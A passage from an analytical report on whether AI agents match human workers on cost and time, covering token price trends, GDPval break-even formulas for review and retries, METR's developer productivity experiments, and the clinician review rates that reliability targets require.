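Ord's figures describe models at their limits. METR (2026) describes another way to measure cost, as the least an agent can spend to reach a given score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series cost about 30 cents per question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question. The decline slows from 66% per quarter just after a model first reaches a score to 32% per quarter two years later.

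These prices are for exam questions and puzzles, not agents' office work. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* (2026), a Portuguese news article on the full Epoch study, lists other limits the researchers acknowledge. Developers may train models specifically for the tests, and real customers don't switch to the cheapest adequate model every time a new one appears.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by tracking list prices across the whole market instead of the cheapest option. Adjusted for the models' capabilities, the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, but it did not fall in 2026. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but notes that this result cannot be used to test Epoch's estimate because its token counts all date from the summer of 2026.

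If the cost of the same work fell 13-fold per year, o3's $350 an hour would drop below an engineer's $120 in about five months. If it fell 40% a year, that would take about two years. Better algorithms and hardware probably justify a rate between the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites estimates of about threefold a year for algorithms and 1.3-fold for hardware, or about fourfold combined. Where prices have fallen faster, it attributes the difference to changes in pricing and to extra training that makes models cheaper to use.

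Prices have fallen again since Zhu's data ended. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, reported in October that the company Silicon Data's index of what customers pay per token was down 54% from its peak in May. He attributes the fall to price cuts, customers moving to cheaper models and longer agent runs, which use more cached input. Lazarevič cites Anthropic's estimate that a typical task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. Opus 5.5's token prices are only 20% lower, but it needs fewer tokens and its cached input is 60% cheaper.

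Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) collected list prices on 10 November and applied them to an example of one million uncached input tokens and 200,000 output tokens:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $8 |
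| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $16 |

The most expensive model costs 80 times as much per token as the cheapest, but the models would not use the same number of tokens or do equally good work on the same task.

Ord's evidence and the price data are compatible because a capability can be very expensive when it first appears and cheap a year or two later, while the newest models keep making more expensive work possible. Epoch AI made a similar point in reply to another of Ord's arguments. It accepted that the cost of each use can be significant in the short run but doubted that this would last. A system may therefore meet a level's quality standard before it reaches cost parity, so any cost result for a level test needs a date.

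### Company bills in 2026

Some companies have been alarmed by their AI bills. In April, Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees". Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) also cited a report by The Information that Uber's chief technology officer had used up the company's AI budget for the year. According to Fortune (2026), Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said the budget ran out in the first four months, and Bloomberg reported that Uber then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them* (2026) notes that The New York Times found individual users with monthly bills above $150,000. A software engineer in Stockholm told the newspaper that he probably spent more than his salary on Claude.

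None of these bills shows that agents cost more than people for the same work. Catanzaro's team helps build Nvidia's own foundation models, according to Tom's Hardware, so its computing costs probably include training and experiments that no number of employees could replace. Uber's exhausted budget shows that the company underestimated how much its engineers would use the tools, but not what it got for the money. Some of the spending may have been wasteful. Landymore describes "tokenmaxxing", in which workers compete to use the most tokens, and reports that Meta bases performance reviews partly on AI use.

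To compare costs, a company needs to know how much usable work its agents did and what people would have charged to do it. At the $54 an hour implied by GDPval's cost analysis, Uber's monthly cap of $1,500 buys about 28 hours of human work. Spending the full cap on an employee's agents is worthwhile if they save more than 28 hours, after subtracting the time spent supervising them, but not if they save only ten. A small bill doesn't show that an agent saves money, since the agent may produce nothing usable.

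When tokens get cheaper, companies may give agents work that nobody would have paid a person to do, so total spending can rise even as each task gets cheaper. Phillips reports, citing the payments company Ramp, that business spending on tokens levelled off in August and September while usage kept rising.

### List prices and the provider's own cost

Zhu notes that caching, discounts for work that can wait, and private agreements with large companies all bring the price customers pay below the provider's list price. The discounts in those agreements are not public, so outsiders can calculate an upper estimate of what a run costs a large company, but not the actual figure.

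The provider's own cost includes chips, electricity, buildings and staff, and much of it is fixed. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) puts Anthropic's lease of one data centre at about $1.25 billion a month. If customers use half as much of that capacity, each token costs Anthropic roughly twice as much to supply, whatever the list price. According to the same analysis, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matches leading proprietary models on long coding tasks at about a sixth of the serving price. Part of that gap is probably profit margin or recovery of training costs, though the models may also need different amounts of computing.

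AI companies may also be charging less than their own costs. Lazarevič describes the argument of Michal Bláha, founder of the Czech watchdog Hlídač státu, that they are charging unsustainably little to win customers and could raise prices later. Lazarevič replies that recent price cuts suggest the opposite may happen, though he allows that they may be temporary. The current price is the right figure for a company deciding whether to use an agent today, but a claim of lasting cost parity also depends on the provider's cost, because a subsidy can end.

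An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware pays these costs directly. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent on one small device corrected defects in simulated circuits. Electricity was the smallest cost, followed by elapsed time. The largest was unmetered labour. For each new type of task, people had to write and calibrate a verification script, prevent runs from accessing each other's answers, and maintain complete records.

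## Adding review, retries and redone work to the calculation

GPT-5's attempts at GDPval tasks cost 76 cents on average, but an expert using one still has to read it, and has to do the task by hand if it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how this affects the model's advantage in an appendix. Their formulas need only four inputs, so anyone can rerun them under other assumptions.

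### One try

In the simplest workflow, an expert gives the task to the model, waits for the draft and reviews it. If the draft is good enough, the expert uses it. If not, the expert discards it and does the task from scratch. The expected time depends on four quantities:

- M is the time the model takes to produce a draft, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- R is the time the expert takes to review the draft, 109 minutes on average.
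- H is the time the expert takes to do the task unaided, 404 minutes on average.
- w is the chance that the draft is good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues use the win rate, which is 39% for GPT-5.

The expert always spends M and R, and spends H only when the draft fails, which has a probability of 1 − w:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The expert would take 404 minutes without the model, so using it saves 44 minutes and makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. Redoing failed drafts takes more than two-thirds of the 360 minutes.

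The same formula also applies to cost. A run costs $0.76, a review $86 and the unaided work $361, so the expected cost is $307 and the cost ratio is 1.18.

### Repeated tries

The expert could also ask for another draft instead of giving up after the first failure. The second attempt happens only if the first fails, with probability 1 − w, and the third only if the first two fail, with probability (1 − w)². If the expert never gives up, the expected time is a geometric series:

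expected time = (M + R) × [1 + (1 − w) + (1 − w)² + …] = (M + R) ÷ w

The second step uses the standard result that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1 ÷ (1 − x) when x is between 0 and 1. An expert who accepts 39% of drafts needs 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6, drafts on average. At 113.5 minutes each, these take 291 minutes, making the expert 1.39 times as fast as when working unaided. The cost per accepted result is about $222, and Patwardhan and colleagues give the cost ratio as 1.63.

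They made the same calculation for OpenAI's older models. A ratio below 1 means that the expert would do better without the model.

| Model | Win rate | Time ratio, one try | Time ratio, repeated tries | Cost ratio, one try | Cost ratio, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
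| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o is the fastest and cheapest of the four by the naive ratio, at 327 times the expert's speed, but an expert who used it would work more slowly than one who didn't. Liu and Li point out that a cheaper run can raise the total cost if it leads to more rework. Here, choosing GPT-4o over GPT-5 saves 69 cents per run but adds about $95 to the expected cost of each task.

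### The break-even win rate

One try saves time only if M + R + (1 − w) × H is less than H, which simplifies to:

w > (M + R) ÷ H

GPT-5 saves time on average only if its win rate exceeds 113.5 ÷ 404, or 28%, because the expert always spends 113.5 minutes for a chance of avoiding 404 minutes of work. To save money, the win rate must exceed $86.76 ÷ $361, or 24%. At a win rate of 26%, using the model would therefore save money but take more time.

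The threshold is the same however many times the expert tries. With up to n tries before the expert does the task by hand, the formulas give:

expected saving = [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] × [H − (M + R) ÷ w]

The first bracket is always positive and grows with n, and the second is positive only if w is above the break-even rate. Each further try therefore adds to the saving when w is above that rate and to the loss when it is below. This is why repeated tries increase the saving with GPT-5 and the loss with GPT-4o.

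The model needs a higher success rate to save anything on short tasks, unless they also take less time to review. According to the paper's summary table, a quarter of the tasks take an expert less than about 2.4 hours. If GPT-5's draft of a 2.4-hour task needed the average 109 minutes of review, the model would have to succeed about 80% of the time to save anything. Short tasks probably take less time to review, so the real figure should be lower.

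### The review ceiling

Even if a model never fails, the total time is still M + R. The time ratio for GPT-5 therefore cannot exceed 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6, in any workflow where an expert spends 109 minutes on every output. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives this limit and relates it to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job a tool cannot speed up limits the overall gain. A model that answered instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7. Lijo's version of the formula also counts the time someone spends specifying the task. If that takes half an hour, the limit drops to about 2.8.

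Faster and cheaper models therefore hardly change the result. If GPT-5 produced its drafts instantly, the one-try time ratio would rise from 1.12 to 1.14. If it were free, the expert would save 76 cents out of $307. Halving the review time to 54.5 minutes would have a larger effect, raising the one-try ratio to 1.32 and the repeated-tries ratio from 1.39 to 2.67. The steep fall in token prices matters mainly to companies that run agents without review.

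Retries take a lot of expert time here because an expert reads every draft. If a program could reject bad drafts first, GPT-5 would take about 11.5 minutes to produce a good one, the expert would review only that one, and the time ratio would be about 3.4. Some programming tasks come with tests that can filter drafts this way, but GDPval's tasks don't. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues built agrees with human graders 66% of the time, which is close to the 71% agreement between two human graders. But a filter that disagrees with the expert on a third of comparisons would reject some good drafts and pass some bad ones.

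### An illustration with GPT-5.2

GPT-5's figures date from 2025, and win rates have since risen a lot. The scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 came without the speed and cost multiples that the formulas need. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI used GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives only the gain over the previous model. GPT-5.2 therefore suits the formulas better than its successors do, although the result is an illustration and not a measurement.

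OpenAI's multiples for GPT-5.2 (over 11 on speed and over 100 on cost), applied to the old human baseline, imply that M is at most 36.7 minutes or $3.61. Nobody has published a review time for GPT-5.2's outputs, so the calculation uses the old review figures of 109 minutes and $86. The table shows the result for the 70.9% of comparisons that GPT-5.2 won or tied, and for the 49.8% it won outright.

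| Measure | Standard for accepting a draft | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Win or tie | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Time | Clear win | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Cost | Win or tie | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Cost | Clear win | 1.3 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.2's time advantage is larger than GPT-5's but far below 11. GPT-5.2 takes longer to run, so its break-even win rate on time is 36%, compared with 28% for GPT-5, and the ceiling on its time advantage is 2.8 instead of 3.6. Experts who do other work during the run lose less time, but the client waits just as long.

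Later models would do somewhat better. A model that ran instantly and had GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% would have a time ratio of 2.4 with one try and 3.1 with repeated tries.

The result also depends heavily on the test that supplies w. *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains 480 tasks, written by investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers, that require an agent to work across several applications. GPT-5.2 passed 23.0% of them on a single try, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0%. With GDPval's running, review and redo times, an expert using GPT-5.2 on these tasks would work at 0.88 times the normal speed. A pass on APEX-Agents isn't equivalent to a win against a professional on GDPval, and its tasks may take longer or shorter to check, so the 0.88 only illustrates the risk of applying a win rate from one kind of work to another.

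### Retries that fail together

The formula for repeated tries assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. But a model that has failed a task once is more likely than average to fail it again, because the task is probably hard for that model.

*The Retry Tax* (2026) studies coding agents that start afresh after each failure. In its simple example, half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and the other half have a 10% chance, so the first attempt succeeds 50% of the time on average. After one failed attempt, 90% of the remaining tasks are hard ones, so the second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. Within four attempts the agent completes 67% of the tasks, compared with 94% if every attempt independently had a 50% chance. It makes an average of two attempts per completed task if it stops after one try, and about 3.4 if it tries up to four times.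 The geometric series, which assumes independent attempts, gives two in both cases.

In OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering compiled software, retries helped less than they would have if the attempts were independent. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four, whereas four independent attempts would have solved about 96%. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four. That is much closer to the 99.98% expected from independent attempts, but it still left about 40 times as many tasks unsolved as expected.

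A retry can also go badly because of the failure itself. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models an agent whose context is contaminated by its last failed attempt. The first try succeeds with probability p₀ and every later one with probability p₁, so the chance of success within K tries is:

p₀ + (1 − p₀) × [1 − (1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹]

When p₁ equals p₀, this reduces to the independent case. Fitting it to the SRE-Bench figures gives a p₁ of about 11% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 56% on the first try, and about 59% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 88%. The fit can't explain why the rates drop. Hard tasks are the likelier cause here, because benchmark attempts normally start from a clean state. In an ongoing session with an agent, both effects could apply.

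Correlated failures could eliminate GPT-5's gain from retries on GDPval. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5 succeeds 90% of the time on a third of the tasks and 13.5% of the time on the rest, which gives the same 39% average. The one-try time ratio is still 1.12. After a failure, though, the next draft has only about an 18% chance of success, below the 28% break-even rate, so the expert would save time by doing the task without the model instead of trying again. Two tries lower the ratio to 1.05, and an expert who kept retrying until the model succeeded would take about 1.5 times as long as one working without it.

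An expert who could recognise the easy third of tasks in advance, and used GPT-5 only for those, would have an overall ratio of 1.26. In Patwardhan and colleagues' formulas, every task goes to the model, so they leave out what an experienced user gains by choosing which tasks to give it.

Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula underestimates the benefit of repeated tries. The expert will probably change the instructions after seeing what went wrong, which should raise the win rate on the next attempt, and will review later drafts faster. This objection is fair if the model misunderstood the request, but weaker if it can't do the task, for example because it can't read a scanned document. These effects push the estimate in opposite directions, so the 1.39 is less certain than the 1.12.

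### Single-try scores and consistency

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single-try score overstates a model's reliability on very simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on one try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on every repeated try, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

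With one try, about 3% of answers need a retry. Over a batch of near-identical jobs, about one family in seven has at least one wrong answer, and the user doesn't know which family. So the user either checks every answer or accepts some errors. A retry would usually fix the error, since the same five models solved every family when Kelly and colleagues gave credit for success within four tries. But someone has to notice the error first, and the single-try score leaves out the cost of checking.

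Cheaper models can be much less consistent. All 12 models that Kelly and colleagues plot solved at least 98.5% of families within four tries, but the share they got right every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A company that picked a model by its best-of-four score could get one that needs correction on most families. The prompts are single questions, not agent tasks, and they are harder than simple questions in general because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

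AA-AnalystAgent provides a similar measure for office work, testing models on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. It's unclear from this figure alone whether failures are independent or concentrated in a few questions. If they are independent, the single-try score is about 91%.

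### Repairing drafts instead of replacing them

The formulas assume that a failed draft is worthless and the expert starts again, but most people would keep what they could. Lijo treats this assumption as decisive and replaces it with a range. The one-try time ratio for GPT-5 is 1.12 if a failed draft has to be fully redone, and 3.56, the ceiling set by review time, if repairs take no time. The true ratio lies between these, but GDPval's data can't narrow the range. If repairing a draft took half as long as doing the task from scratch, the ratio would be about 1.7.

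Assuming that experts redo every failed draft from scratch understates the model's value when repairing the draft would be cheaper. It overstates that value when an expert spends two hours trying to repair a draft, then gives up and starts again, because it leaves out those two hours.

The share of drafts that fail depends on the standard. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to the professional's work. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning that a client could use the output but the professional's was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic" because of errors such as a wrong diagnosis. The new graders preferred the model's output in another 23%.

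If an organisation rejected only the bad and catastrophic drafts, GPT-5's acceptance rate would be about 82% instead of 39%. The time ratio would then be about 2.2 with one try and 2.9 with repeated tries. But much of the accepted work would be worse than a professional's, so the lower standard gives up quality parity. The 1.12 ratio is a reasonable answer for a firm that needs professional quality, and 2.2 is reasonable for one that needs usable work. Anyone running a level test has to state which standard they are using.

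The 39% probably also includes ties, although Patwardhan and colleagues count only clear wins in w. If w is the 35.5% that GPT-5 won outright, the ratios drop to 1.08 and 1.26. Counting ties still makes sense in the formula, because an expert has no reason to redo a draft as good as their own.

### Review, human mistakes and long tasks

The formulas also assume that the reviewer catches every bad draft and accepts every good one. Accepting a bad draft looks like a saving because the expert doesn't redo the task, but the cost appears later. The expert also does unnecessary work when the reviewer rejects a good draft. Both errors make the calculated advantage too large, and both are likely, since GDPval's graders often disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues say their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be far larger than the cost of the task.

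The human side of the ratio leaves out both review and mistakes, which favours the professional. If every human deliverable also needed a 109-minute review, including those that replace the model's failed drafts, GPT-5's time ratio would rise from 1.12 to 1.20 with one try and from 1.39 to 1.76 with repeated tries. The break-even win rate would fall from 28% to 22%.

Using averages introduces an error in the other direction. The calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, which is correct only if failures are equally common on short and long tasks. Win rates fall as tasks get longer, so the expert spends more time redoing work than the formula predicts. For example, if half the tasks took 100 minutes with a 50% win rate and half took 708 minutes with a 28% win rate, the averages would still be 404 minutes and 39%, but the one-try time ratio would be 1.03 instead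 of 1.12. A modest correction of this kind could therefore remove most of GPT-5's advantage.

All of these results depend on R, and the 109 minutes measures grading, not workplace review. GDPval's graders ranked at least two deliverables side by side and wrote detailed justifications, which a colleague checking one draft wouldn't have to do, so this extra work inflates the 109 minutes as an estimate of review time. Other differences lower it. The graders usually had a professional's version to compare with the model's, which makes mistakes easier to spot, and they had to choose the better document, not sign off on every figure.

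## How much checking and correcting people do in practice

Studies that time people doing their own work with and without AI give better evidence of how much checking agents need than GDPval's 109 minutes of grading. The measured times include writing instructions, reading the output and fixing it, so nobody has to assume how long each of these takes.

### A randomised study of experienced developers

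METR ran the best-known study of this kind between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their large open-source projects. Each developer listed real issues (bug reports and feature requests) and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

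The 246 issues took two hours each on average. After finishing one, the developer submitted the code to the project, another developer typically reviewed it, and the first developer made any changes the reviewer wanted. Becker and colleagues added up the first developer's hours before and after that review, so their total includes checking the AI's code and making the reviewer's changes, but not the reviewer's own time. The developers reported these hours themselves, although they typically recorded their screens as they worked.

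Developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts a 38% cut. A test of time parity that relied on the developers' own estimates would have wrongly shown that AI saved time.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, found evidence for five, and warn that many of these are specific to the setting. The developers knew their projects well, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards. AI may help people more if they are new to a project or their work is easier to check.

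The choice of tasks may also have affected the result. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the study missed some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

### What a second analysis adds

Lijo reran METR's public data and reproduced the 19% slowdown. That figure is a geometric mean, which treats changes as proportions, so halving the time on one task cancels doubling it on another. The effect of AI on total hours is instead measured by the ratio of the average times. By that measure, issues in the same data took 24% longer with AI.

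Say two tasks each take 60 minutes by hand, but with AI one takes 30 minutes and the other 120. The geometric mean stays at 60 minutes, while the total rises from 120 minutes to 150, an increase of 25%.

Both of Lijo's figures correct for the random assignment, which happened to give AI to issues that the developers had forecast to take 9% longer on average. Without that correction, total hours were 34% higher with AI. The 95% confidence interval for METR's 19% figure runs from 2% to 39%. Lijo uses a method better suited to so few developers and gets an interval that just includes zero. Reliably detecting a 10% change would take about 1,350 issues at the same level of noise.

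We can't calculate from these data the share of issues on which AI saved time, because a developer did each issue only once. Suppose four issues done by hand took 1, 2, 3 and 4 hours, and four similar ones done with AI took 1.2, 2.2, 3.2 and 4.2 hours. AI may have added 12 minutes to every issue and saved time on none. But it could also have saved time on three of the four, if the issue that took 4.2 hours would have taken 1 hour by hand and the others 2, 3 and 4. For METR's data, Lijo calculates that the share could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. A level test that tried to report the share of tasks on which an agent saves time would have the same problem, unless comparable people did each task both with and without the agent.

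Developers spent 14.9 minutes making changes after review when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't, on the 230 issues where this time was recorded. The 5.2-minute difference could be due to chance. It is also small compared with the total slowdown of roughly 20 to 30 minutes per issue, so most of the extra time came before the code reached a reviewer.

### METR's 2026 follow-up

The 19% figure is for tools from early 2025. METR (2026) reports on a newer experiment that began in August 2025, by which time many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

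METR calls this an unreliable signal because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people.

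These choices probably hid some of the benefit of AI, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the gain. It thinks developers in early 2026 probably save more time than they did a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. This is the most suitable result to cite for recent tools, and it supports neither the earlier finding of a slowdown nor a large measured speed-up.

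The experiment also had a timing problem that will affect any test of agents. Some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. When one person supervises several agents, it makes more sense to measure how much that person finishes in a week. METR is considering a design in which each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing, though it expects even more people to refuse to join the no-AI group.

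METR has also tried cheaper methods. In a February 2026 analysis of its own staff's work, it estimated human time from transcripts of conversations with coding agents by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. This method records when people were working with the agent, but it could miss the long stretches of silent reading that careful review involves. METR also had to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. In May, it surveyed people about how much faster AI made them, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

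Epoch AI estimated how much time Codex saved by having language models judge how long the same work would take an unaided engineer. It treats the result as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different instead of doing all of that work by hand.

### Timed studies of other work

AI has saved people much more time in some other experiments. Lijo collects several in which researchers measured both time and quality:

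| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A short programming task | 56% less | No significant change |
| Professional writing | 40% less | Grades up 18% |
| Consulting tasks that suited the model | 25% less | Scores up 30–34% |
| A consulting task chosen to be hard for the model | 18–30% less | Wrong answers up 14–25 percentage points |
| Physicians reasoning about cases | 2 minutes more per case | Scores up 6.5% |

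The time needed for checking may explain part of the difference from METR's first result. In the programming experiment, developers wrote a very basic web server and ran automatic tests on it, so they could see at once whether the AI's code worked. METR's developers had to fit their changes into a huge project and satisfy a demanding reviewer. The consultants with the hard task saved time but gave more wrong answers, which suggests that they saved some of that time by skipping checks they should have done.

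### Review and rework at companies

Companies publish many figures on how much code AI writes, but few on how long people spend reviewing it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reported that AI generated three-quarters of new code at Google and that human developers reviewed it. Google also said that agents and developers working together had completed a complex code migration six times faster than a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported that by October 2026 Pichai, Google's chief executive, was calling the percentage "meaningless" because AI influenced every part of the code.

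In the same month, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The 88% figure is better evidence of how much people are involved than the share of code that AI writes, but it doesn't measure how much time they spent. A person may have typed one sentence of guidance or spent a day rewriting the code. The other 12% may also have taken some human time if someone reviewed those changes before release.

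If those 12% used to take an average amount of work and now took no human time, output per engineer would rise by about 14%. Any larger gain would have to come from people spending less time on the other 88%, and the figure doesn't measure that time. Mathur (2026) reported in November, in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credits AI self-improvement with much of the recent progress in its models. He also said that Google would keep human oversight of the process. His remarks don't replace the October figure, because a lab's models can improve faster without people spending less time on each change.

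Pichai also said that code rollbacks had fallen by a third. A rollback restores an earlier version of the software after a problem, so the drop is a sign that Google is redoing less work. The figure covers only problems serious enough to undo a release, not the corrections that developers make beforehand.

Finished work can also pile up waiting for review. Suppose a reviewer needs 45 minutes per change and so can handle ten in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If agents submit 12 a day, the backlog grows by two a day. After 20 working days, the queue holds 40 changes, and a new one waits four working days for review. The queue doesn't raise the wage cost per change, but it can keep the agent from reaching time parity. One computational biologist quoted in a Google DeepMind essay on agents in science expects researchers to start their day by reviewing what their agents did overnight. Under that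 routine, work finished at 8 p.m. waits 13 hours for a reviewer who arrives at 9 a.m.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies track how researchers divide their time and look back at how well their review worked. They also suggest that outside groups build time-tracking software for this purpose. They say it is unclear how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI.

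### Agentic ROI

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a measure of whether an agent is worth using, which they call agentic return on investment, or agentic ROI:

agentic ROI = (agent's quality − human quality) × (human time without the agent − human time with it) ÷ cost of the agent

If either difference is negative, it counts as zero. Human time with the agent includes writing the request, clarifying it, asking for improvements and checking the result, so the formula measures human time much better than the naive ratio does. But because the formula multiplies the two differences, an agent whose work exactly matches the human baseline scores zero, however many hours it saves, unless the evaluator sets the baseline at a lower, merely acceptable standard. The formula therefore can't serve as a test of parity without changes.

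Liu and colleagues surveyed 34 people who regularly use agents, asking how many minutes an agent saves per task after prompting, review and correction. Respondents reported the largest savings for coding and research, and small savings for office work, online shopping and personal assistance. The tasks with small savings are often short. For example, adding a meeting to a calendar takes seconds by hand, and explaining to an agent which days to avoid can take longer. The respondents didn't mind waiting for an agent, because they did other things in the meantime.

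The ranking agrees with the break-even formula, but it relies on the recollections of 34 people, and developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own savings. Agentic ROI correlated strongly (0.95) with how usable the respondents found agents, but the correlation covers only five kinds of work, and the same people gave both sets of ratings.

### How much review a reliability target requires

READY, a test by Chatrath and colleagues, estimates how many cases a person has to review, not how long the reviews take. In this test, GPT-5.4 needed more review than Claude Sonnet 5, which was almost equally accurate. Each agent answered all 750 clinical questions and gave its confidence in each answer. The researchers used half of the cases to choose a confidence threshold, so that the organisation would accept answers above it unread and send the rest to a clinician. They then tested the same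 threshold on the other half, where accuracy had to exceed the 76% target with 95% confidence.

The accuracy of the combined system depends on both groups of answers:

combined accuracy = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

For Sonnet 5, clinicians reviewed 29.6% of cases and the agent was right on about 84% of the rest. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of cases right, which gives a combined accuracy of 85.6%. The table shows figures for some of the other agents.

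| Agent | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to a clinician | Met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | yes |

GLM-5.2 was as accurate as the two best agents and had the lowest review rate, but its combined accuracy of 76.2% was too close to the target to rule out luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that worked required reviewing everything, which saves no reviewing.

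The share of cases needing review also rises steeply with the accuracy target. At a target of 85%, every agent needed a clinician to review more than 90% of cases. No agent could reach a target above 90%, because the researchers assumed reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

READY did not time clinicians, so working out the cost of their reviews requires assuming how long each one takes. If a review took 20 minutes, GPT-5.4 would need 7.8 minutes of clinician time per case and Sonnet 5 would need 5.9. The real gap could be wider or narrower, because the cases on which an agent is unsure may also be harder for a person. An organisation repeating the exercise would also need to prepare several hundred cases with known answers, which adds to the set-up cost.

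### What to charge for at each level of autonomy

A person can approve every step of an agent's work, approve only the finished result, check a sample of results, or check nothing.

Suppose a job takes a person 120 minutes by hand. An agent runs for 40 minutes and fails one time in five. The person takes 30 minutes to read the finished result, always notices if the agent failed, and redoes a failed job by hand. Someone who instead approves every step makes 20 decisions of 90 seconds each, stays at the screen throughout, and corrects mistakes early enough that no run fails.

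| Review | Person's time per job | Average elapsed time | Failures that reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 70 minutes | 70 minutes | none |
| Every result | 54 minutes | 94 minutes | none |
| A random fifth of results | 11 minutes | 51 minutes | 16% of jobs |
| None | 0 minutes | 40 minutes | 20% of jobs |

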